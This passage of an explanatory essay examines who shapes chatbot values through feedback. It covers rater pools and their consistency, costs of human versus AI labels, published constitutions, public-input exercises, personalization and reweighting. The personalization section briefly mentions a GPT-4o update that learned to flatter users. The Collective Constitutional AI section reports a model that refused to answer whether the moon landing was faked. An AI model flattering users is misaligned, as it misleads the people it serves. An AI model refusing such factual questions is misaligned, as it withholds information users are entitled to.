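To steer a model this way, a developer also needs a record of each rater's past judgments. The gap was 2.3 points when the software could link only 16 past ratings to each person, instead of 288. The risk is higher in concentrated pools, because a developer that relies on the same few busy people will have long records for all of them.

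The study shows the effects deliberate steering can have, but it looked at road hazards, which are fairly different from moral values. It is unknown whether ordinary scheduling has similar effects by accident, for instance because evening workers happen to receive most of the political questions. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how a developer assigned the work as well as how much each person did.

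### One acceptable answer or several?

The simplest question to ask a rater is which answer is better. Asking whether each one is acceptable takes more judgments, but it can show that people would be happy with several of the answers.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked this longer question in Malaysia. They drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three models each answer 107 prompts. For each prompt, three of the 20 participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

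On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of a majority of the three participants. A system that keeps one winner for each prompt would discard the other approved answers. Answer A won on 57 prompts, answer B on 36 and answer C on 14, but a majority accepted A on 79, B on 80 and C on 73.

Participants accepted about 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, around 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that people were permissive, but not that the accepted answers represented different cultural viewpoints. The written explanations are better evidence of that. The researchers also chose prompts on which values were likely to differ, so the share would probably be different for ordinary requests.

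A's large lead over B is also odd, because B received slightly more approvals in total (220 to 212). With only three judges per answer, ties are common, and the paper says an arbitrary rule may break them. The results would make sense if ties went to whichever answer came first in the list, which would mean that a minor programming decision made A look like the clear favorite.

Small panels are also less reliable at picking the answer most people prefer. If 30% of people prefer an answer, a panel of three will give it a majority about 22% of the time. A panel of nine will do so about 10% of the time, but costs three times as much.

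Chua and colleagues did not train a model. A standard reward model would keep some of this information, because its scores reflect the share of labels each answer received. But if a developer buys only one judgment per item, an item on which people split 60 to 40 looks the same as one on which everyone agrees, and the reward model can detect the disagreement only from similar items.

A developer that has already paid for several ratings can average them, as Ali and colleagues did, and keep the disagreement at no extra cost.

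### Do raters mean what they say?

People sometimes answer a question without having an opinion on it. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some preference data has the same problem.

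The researchers first looked at PRISM for cases in which a person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a simple greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the first person had no real preference and the second was torn between seeing the answer as balanced and seeing it as evasive.

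A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. The researchers found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged content 13.19 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. This matters more than random inconsistency, which would tend to average out. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

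The remaining raters may still have been wrong. Someone who gives almost every request a score of 100 will look very consistent, so this filter may favor strict raters as well as thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve one. But the filtering did change whether nearly one request in five counted as harmful or acceptable.

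The study did not vary raters' pay or time, so it can't show that raters judge less carefully when they have less of either, though there are reasons to suspect they do. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that careful thinking takes effort from the rater, while the company can't directly observe the quality of the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to design payments that encourage effort under these conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions change how the same person judges during a job, and proposes a way to audit for it.

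To check a rater's consistency, a developer has to pay for some judgments twice. At $1 per judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 items adds $500, which most commercial projects could afford. The results are harder to act on, because an inconsistent rater may be careless or may see two sides of a difficult question. A developer also can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. In PluriHarms, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

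### What does it cost to replace people?

AI feedback saves the most money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human sample costs $1.30 to $1.55. This estimate covers only labor, because it divides the $60,000 or more that Anthropic paid crowdworkers for its 2022 red-teaming project by the number of conversations. To make each synthetic sample, one model wrote a conversation with two possible answers and another chose between them. This cost about one cent per sample for general requests and two cents for summaries. Judging accounted for nearly all of that cost, because the second model voted 32 times on each pair.

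Two other sources give prices for simpler judgments. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a price for one human preference judgment and compare it with what they paid for one from GPT-4o. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had both people and GPT-5.2 label short TikTok comments.

| What the price covers | Person | Model | How many times as much a person costs |
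|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a preferred answer (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30–1.55 | $0.0102–0.0194 | About 70–150 |
| One preference judgment (Raghavendra and colleagues) | $0.67 | $0.0011 | About 600 |
| Label for one comment (Hakimi and colleagues) | $0.083 | $0.001 | About 80 |

With such a large gap in price, a developer can spend most of its budget on people and still get most of its data from a model. If a fraction α of the budget goes to people, then

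human samples / AI samples = α / (1 − α) × (price of an AI sample / price of a human sample)

For general requests, Banerjee and colleagues price a human sample at about 130 times an AI one. At that ratio, a developer that spends 90% of its money on people gets more than 14 AI samples for every human one. If the AI judge counts as one rater, the effective number of raters is below 1.2, however many people the developer hires. To get roughly equal numbers of each, it would have to spend 99% on people.

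### What did a fixed budget buy in training?

Banerjee and colleagues also trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on human or AI data that cost the same amount. Another AI model judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer. At every budget tested with both kinds of data, from $100 to $1,000, the models trained on AI data did at least as well as those trained on human data. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human samples or about 98,000 AI ones.

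Most of the benefit from the AI data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Spending more helped little and sometimes did harm. The best human data kept improving the models as spending rose. On general requests, it overtook the AI data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, it never caught up. A small amount of human data made one model worse. Its summaries beat the reference 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human samples, and 52% after 10,000.

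The comparison depends a lot on the assumed price of human data. The researchers tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese company Skywork AI's cost for human labels at only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At $0.10 each, the 10,000 samples that Banerjee and colleagues priced at $13,000 would cost $1,000. However, Skywork's annotators judged existing answers, while the higher estimate comes from a project in which people also had to hold a conversation.

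Two other features of the experiment could favor the AI data. The human and AI datasets contained different answers as well as different judgments, so the results do not isolate the effect of who judged. The final judge was also an AI model, which may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the model that labeled the training data. Two of the researchers each checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the test was small.

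Models trained on a mixture of both sources usually did worse than models trained on the better source alone. A more careful way of combining them might do better. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human labels to correct for the AI judge's bias, and reports better results than simply pooling the two kinds of data.

These tests show that a developer with a few hundred dollars has a strong reason to use AI feedback. None of them measured the models' values, so they can't show whether the resulting model would give different moral advice.

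### Can cheap labels move a political line?

The best evidence that cheap labels can shift a judgment about values comes from Hakimi and colleagues. They wanted to distinguish hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 comments, and the 3,800 used as training data cost $316. GPT-5.2 labeled about 26,000 comments for $28.

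The researchers used each set of labels to train four small language models to recognize hostile comments, then tested the models against the crowdworkers' majority verdicts on other comments. Three of the four did better with the larger set of AI labels. By this measure, the developer gets a more accurate system for about a tenth of the price.

The AI models and the crowdworkers disagreed widely about comments on border control, but the topic was too small to have much effect on overall accuracy. The researchers tried four combinations of model and settings, and all of them labeled more of these comments hostile than the crowdworkers did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. A company that looked only at the overall score could therefore adopt the cheaper labels and start removing many more comments about borders without noticing.

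Mistakes might also be harder to catch, because platforms often send human moderators the cases a system is least sure about, and errors made with high confidence can escape review. Systems trained on the crowdworkers' labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. For systems trained on GPT-5.2's labels, the range was 11% to 30%.

The wording of the question and the choice of model also affected which comments were labeled hostile. When GPT-5.2 answered one broad question about each comment, it labeled comments about welfare and economic competition hostile 28.7 percentage points more often than people did. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The gap on welfare fell to 0.7 points, but the gap on border control was still 49 points. Another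 model, Qwen3.5, had a gap of 15.9 points on welfare with the same two questions.

The crowdworkers are also an imperfect standard, because all six lived in Germany, most were white, and the researchers did not select them for a balance of political views. A different panel might have agreed more with the AI models about borders. The researchers trained systems to classify comments, and nobody has checked whether similar labels would change how a chatbot discusses immigration.

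### Fewer than 20 people and 26 million labels

Developers can also use a few people to guide a much larger number of AI judgments. Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million of them to train its reward models. According to Liu and colleagues, fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human labeling, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

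That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or one for every 220 to 330 pairs in the final dataset. At the company's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 each, they would have cost $8,000 to $84,000. According to the paper, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, a figure consistent with this total but much less precise.

An annotator's judgment about one pair could affect the labels of other pairs in two ways. When AI judges labeled a new pair, the researchers gave them up to eight similar pairs that people had already judged, to use as examples. The researchers also trained a reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it, together with a second check by other models, to decide which of the millions of existing labels to keep.

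In an experiment on the first round of data, human filtering by this small group raised the reward model's average score on standard tests by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by just 0.1. The finished models set records on seven of these tests, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters. For questions with a right answer, this looks like a very good use of a small budget.

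On subjective pairs in the human-verified set, people working without AI tools agreed with the recorded labels only 76% of the time. Different annotators could easily have labeled the other 24% the other way, and the AI judges then used such labels as examples. The company also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, discarded pairs the annotators could not decide, and had annotators follow a written guideline for each pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach "may not fully capture minority preferences". More than 95% of the pairs were in English.

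A small group's influence can also spread beyond one company, because developers reuse each other's work. The researchers found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a widely used test, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Someone who checked whether several of these models agreed would learn little about whether different groups of people would agree.

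### Who writes the principles?

A constitution can give even fewer people even more influence. Suppose its writers add a sentence saying that an assistant should leave personal decisions to the user. An AI judge comparing two answers about lending money to a brother will then tend to favor the one that only lists things to consider. It will apply the same sentence to every similar comparison, whether there are a hundred or ten million. A paid rater with the same opinion affects only the comparisons they see, and other raters may disagree.

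The people who write the principles for AI feedback can also revise them cheaply. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate, producing a million new AI samples under a revised principle would cost about $10,000, while a million human samples would cost at least $1.3 million.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and say it plays a crucial role in training. The document lists five authors, two of them lead authors, and acknowledges several Claude models, many other contributors and reviewers from outside the company. This group is tiny compared with the number of people who use Claude.

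On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses its 20,000-word constitution in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. Since examples may shape a model's values more than comparisons do, the constitution's writers may have more influence than they would if it only guided an AI judge.

But the authors don't fully control how a model interprets their words. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 answered the same two questions about TikTok comments but differed on welfare, and a constitution contains many terms that are harder to apply than the ones in those questions. Some of the authors' influence therefore passes to whoever trained the judge. Anthropic also still uses paid raters, and it does not disclose in its September 2026 system card how much their choices count relative to the constitution.

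A published constitution has one clear advantage over a small pool of raters: outsiders can read it. Anyone can object to a sentence in Anthropic's document, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine the tastes of the 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that some criticisms of RLHF extend to Constitutional AI, and the first problem it raises is whose feedback counts. Although the public can object to a constitution, its authors and the people they choose to consult decide what it says unless the developer seeks public input.

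## Who should have a say, and what would it cost to widen it?

Whether a developer needs the public's views depends on what it wants from the people it asks. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Raters who extend the designers' judgment apply it to cases the designers have no time to decide. If a designer thinks a rater got a case wrong, the designer can overrule the rater. Raters who give evidence tell the designers something they don't already know about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence without a better source are unreasonable. Raters with authority make the decision because they represent the people it affects, and the designers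 should act on it even if they still disagree. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group could have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to accept their decisions.

### A medical question and a political sketch

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets. Raters whose role is to apply the company's judgment would check whether the answer follows the company's guidelines, for example by suggesting that the person ask a pharmacist, so their ratings can only be as good as those guidelines.

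If the company wants evidence that the answer is correct, a small expert pool is the right choice. If each pharmacist judges such answers correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five pharmacists will be right 99% of the time. If laypeople are right 60% of the time, it takes about 137 of them to do as well. At an assumed hourly rate of $100 per pharmacist and $20 per layperson, the five pharmacists cost $500 an hour and the 137 laypeople cost $2,740. If a popular misconception makes laypeople right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

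A representative group can't determine by vote whether a drug combination is safe. But medical answers also involve choices that don't follow from pharmacology, such as how much risk a chatbot should let an adult take before it refuses to help. Pharmacists can estimate the risk, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much of it other people may accept. Patients also have evidence that pharmacists lack, including whether they understood the chatbot's answer.

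Suppose someone asks for a comic sketch about a named government minister a week before an election. Raters could extend the company's judgment by applying its policy on politicians. They could also provide evidence. For example, a lawyer could assess whether the sketch is defamatory, and a representative sample could show how many people find it offensive. The company shouldn't remove people from that sample for disagreeing with the majority, because their disagreement is part of what it wants to measure.

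Neither kind of evidence settles whether a widely used chatbot should mock candidates just before an election. Coyne recommends giving representatives authority over political controversies like this one. Five political scientists would be a poor substitute because, although they know more about elections, their taste in satire shouldn't count for more than anyone else's. Five people chosen at random would also be too few, since the majority on such a small panel can easily differ from the majority of the public.

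Coyne would also let representatives decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. This example is harder to accept because the question has a correct answer, and a vote for refusal would keep it from users who sincerely want to know. Someone could support public authority over satire and still oppose it for this question.

The instructions should tell raters whether to apply the company's judgment or their own. Raters would apply the company's if asked which answer best fits its policy, but might use their own if asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer. Coyne warns against advertising raters as independent while selecting them for agreement with the company, because the company then seems to share responsibility for decisions that are its own. He recommends separate procedures for different qualities, with different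 raters where necessary. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

### The case for developer control

Accountability is one reason to leave decisions with the developer. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, it should be clear who is responsible. The developer remains responsible when raters only apply its judgment to more cases, but it can shift some of the responsibility to experts or representatives if it had good reason not to overrule them.

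Critics can object that a company may be responsible without having to answer to the people it affects. Users can switch to another chatbot, but the minister in the sketch can't. Defenders can point to published rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a public reference point that people can critique and help improve. But OpenAI decides which criticisms to accept, as Anthropic does for its constitution, and US lawmakers may have limited power to change this. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) calls such documents the point of highest leverage in alignment, but warns that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

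Developers can also argue that they are better placed to write coherent rules. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on three proposals about satire:

| | Write satire about politicians | Treat all politicians alike | Refuse to mock the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's answers are consistent, but no chatbot can follow all three majority decisions. Developers' own rules are often unclear too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* (2025) that its Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation. But one team can fix a conflict when it notices it, while people who vote on separate statements may never see it. A public body could do the same if it discussed and voted on the rules as a whole, but this would take much more time than a survey.

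Safety is probably the strongest argument for developer control. A million political messages tailored to individual voters could distort an election even though any one of them may do no harm, and people who judge one answer at a time have little reason to think about the combined effect. The objection is that the company would be judging its own case, and could cite safety to reject ideas that are merely expensive or embarrassing. It could meet much of this objection by limiting its veto to a published list of dangers and explaining each use. The safety argument doesn't give the company a special claim to decide other matters, such as how a condolence letter should sound.

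### The case for public authority

The case for public authority starts with the fact that a chatbot's default behavior affects many people who had no part in choosing it. Coyne writes that leaving such choices to designers risks elitism and paternalism. Random selection gives everyone in the chosen population an equal chance to take part, including people who would never apply for rating work or press a feedback button.

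But it is unclear which population should choose. A thousand Americans have no better claim to decide for a user in Kenya than a company's employees do. Supporters can reply that developers already apply their own rules worldwide, and that countries could have different defaults on matters such as satire. Local defaults could make things worse, however, if a country's majority wanted to silence a minority, so some rights would have to be exempt from the vote.

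Another objection is that most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to write good rules. One answer is a citizens' assembly, a representative group that studies an issue before making recommendations. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, but independence matters for chatbot rules too, because a developer that picks the participants, questions and counting method can influence the result before anyone votes. Assigning some items by a public rule, as in the earlier study of road hazards, would limit one form of this influence.

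### Broad paid samples

The simplest remedy is to pay a wider range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, the dataset behind several studies discussed earlier. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork platform. They asked participants to split their conversations with chatbots between neutral topics, values and controversies, and linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

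The PRISM task paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, or £10.50 per person. Paying all 1,500 participants cost about £15,750 (roughly $20,000) before platform fees and staff time. That is about 4% of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as a smaller one. PRISM has far less data than a commercial developer would want, but these figures suggest that pay is not the main obstacle to consulting more people.

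Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a narrow group chooses for everyone. They identified the model each group liked best, then measured how well it would suit the rest of the population. Larger and more representative groups chose models that served the population better, especially its minorities. This is good evidence that it matters who chooses, although the researchers had the groups choose among existing models rather than training a new one on each group's feedback.

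The Community Alignment dataset from Meta, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is larger and covers more languages:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |

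If each comparison in Community Alignment took five minutes, which is only a guess, pay would have totaled about $540,000 to $1.75 million. A large commercial developer could afford that, unlike most academic groups. The sample is also less balanced than its size suggests. The subsets that Meta's researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 people in total, all from the US, France, Italy, Brazil or India.

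Recruiting different people helps only if they can choose between different answers. Before building the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in these five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each. Some answers emphasized tradition and religion, while others emphasized reason and social change. Some emphasized economic and physical security, while others emphasized individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely within every country, but 21 leading models almost always favored reason and autonomy when they answered in English. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

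Developers usually have a model generate several answers independently, so raters may see four versions of the same view. With this method, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. The share of sets with an answer that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%.

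The change also improved training. Models fine-tuned toward particular values on ordinary sets of answers expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time, close to chance. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets did so about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not that people liked the fine-tuned models better. Still, changing the instruction costs almost nothing, and it worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models.

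### Public input to a constitution

Members of the public could help write the principles instead of rating thousands of answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

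Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers used the votes to sort people into two opinion groups, then gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90% of group A and 85% of group B agree, the score is 0.77 and the statement passes. If 99% of A and 60% of B agree, the score is 0.59 and the statement fails. If A is nine times as large as B, the failing statement has 95% support overall, compared with 89.5% for the passing one. The rule therefore gives a smaller group considerable power to block a statement, but only if the sorting method identifies it as a group. With just two groups, a minority of 3%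 would probably be sorted into a larger group and lack that power.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic already had. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, which makes this an unusually well-controlled test of what public input changes.

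The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test. The two did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness they slightly favored the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

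The two models' answers differed in tone and sometimes in substance. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were slightly less similar to those of every US political group than the other model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Public input can therefore change a model without making it share the public's political opinions.

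If participants each spent 20 minutes at $15 an hour, their total pay would have been about $5,000. The staff work was probably more expensive, and it gave the researchers a lot of influence. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, cut 1,127 submissions to 275, set the passing score, merged similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions. They made many of these choices carefully and explained them publicly, but the participants did not make them. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

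### OpenAI's 2025 exercise

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before the exercise it reported in August 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For that exercise, it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the US. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

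OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The 80% therefore doesn't establish that people would endorse the Model Spec itself.

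OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, then reviewed them internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The new text allows political content for a broad audience, about any topic or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. This rule would seem to allow a sketch for the general public about a named minister.

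OpenAI did not adopt two other ideas that many participants supported. The first was to have the models produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI judged the risk of large-scale individual targeting too high. The second was to allow erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed this change until it had done more research and product work. Consistent with the first decision, OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one.

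These decisions may have been right, because participants judged individual answers without weighing the wider consequences, and some dangers, such as tailored propaganda, appear mainly at scale. But the decisions show that participants only gave input, while OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and made the final decision. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. Paying all 1,000 participants $20 an hour for a two-hour follow-up would have cost around $40,000.

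### Personalized models

Personalization avoids some disagreements by giving people different answers. One user could get blunt advice and another a list of things to consider. Personalization also weakens the link between how much feedback people give and how much they influence others, because a user who rates a thousand answers would mainly change their own chatbot.

The difficulty is that a developer needs enough information about each person. Suppose someone prefers the blunter of two answers half the time. After 19 comparisons, the median per person in PRISM, an estimate of that rate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. After 67, the median in Community Alignment, it would be off by about 6 points. This assumes that every comparison is about bluntness, but a real chatbot would have to learn many preferences at once. Demographic information may not help much, since it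 did not improve predictions of PRISM participants' choices in the study described earlier.

People who give little feedback will mostly get the default, so someone still has to decide what it should be. OpenAI also calls a model's defaults powerful, even though it invests in personalization. A developer could offer several defaults and let users pick one, which would require much less data from each person.

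Personalization also suits some questions better than others. A patient who dislikes caveats still needs to know about a dangerous drug interaction. The minister in the sketch has a stake in what it says, even if it suits the user's sense of humor. A model that learns to give people what they like may learn to flatter them, as the GPT-4o update did. The experiments with varied answers show that developers can steer models toward different values, but they must still decide which differences to allow.

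### Reweighting the feedback a developer already has

Reweighting counts some labels more than others so that the data better reflects the population. Suppose the population is split evenly between groups X and Y, but a developer has 900 labels from X and 100 from Y on whether a chatbot should write political satire. If 70% of the labels from X and 20% of those from Y favor satire, the unweighted total is 65% in favor.

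To give the groups equal influence, the developer multiplies each label from X by 0.556 and each label from Y by 5. Each group then has a total weight of 500, and support for satire falls to 45%, which reverses the majority without any new labels.

This makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on 100 labels. The usual measure of the loss is

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

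The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. Dividing 1,000² by 2,778 gives 360, so the weighted data is about as precise as 360 equally weighted labels. For a question on which people are evenly divided, the typical error rises from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the 20-point distortion that the weighting removes.

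The formula treats the labels as independent, although several may come from the same person. Suppose 90 people in X gave 10 labels each and five people in Y gave 20 each. Before reweighting, the effective number of raters is about 91. Afterward, each of the five people in Y supplies 10% of the total weight, and the effective number falls to about 19. Reweighting can thus equalize the groups' total weights while giving a few individuals much more influence.

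Another 250 labels from Y would help more, bringing the effective number of labels back to about 1,000. At the earlier illustrative prices of $200 to prepare a rater and $1 per label, ten new people giving 25 labels each would cost $2,250. Reweighting alone costs almost nothing, but the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to and decide which groups to balance. Two sexes, five age bands, four regions and three religions make 120 combinations, or about eight labels each in a dataset of 1,000.

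Weighting by group cannot add views that nobody gave. If Y includes a religious minority and none of its members took part, multiplying the weight of Y's data by five still leaves them out. The extra weight goes to other members of Y, who may disagree with them. Weighting by group works only if the people who took part resemble the members of their group who did not.

Views can also be missing because raters never saw an answer that expressed them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of them. Counting that choice five times would strengthen the reward model's preference for one secular reply over another, but it would not show that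 the rater wanted a religious one.
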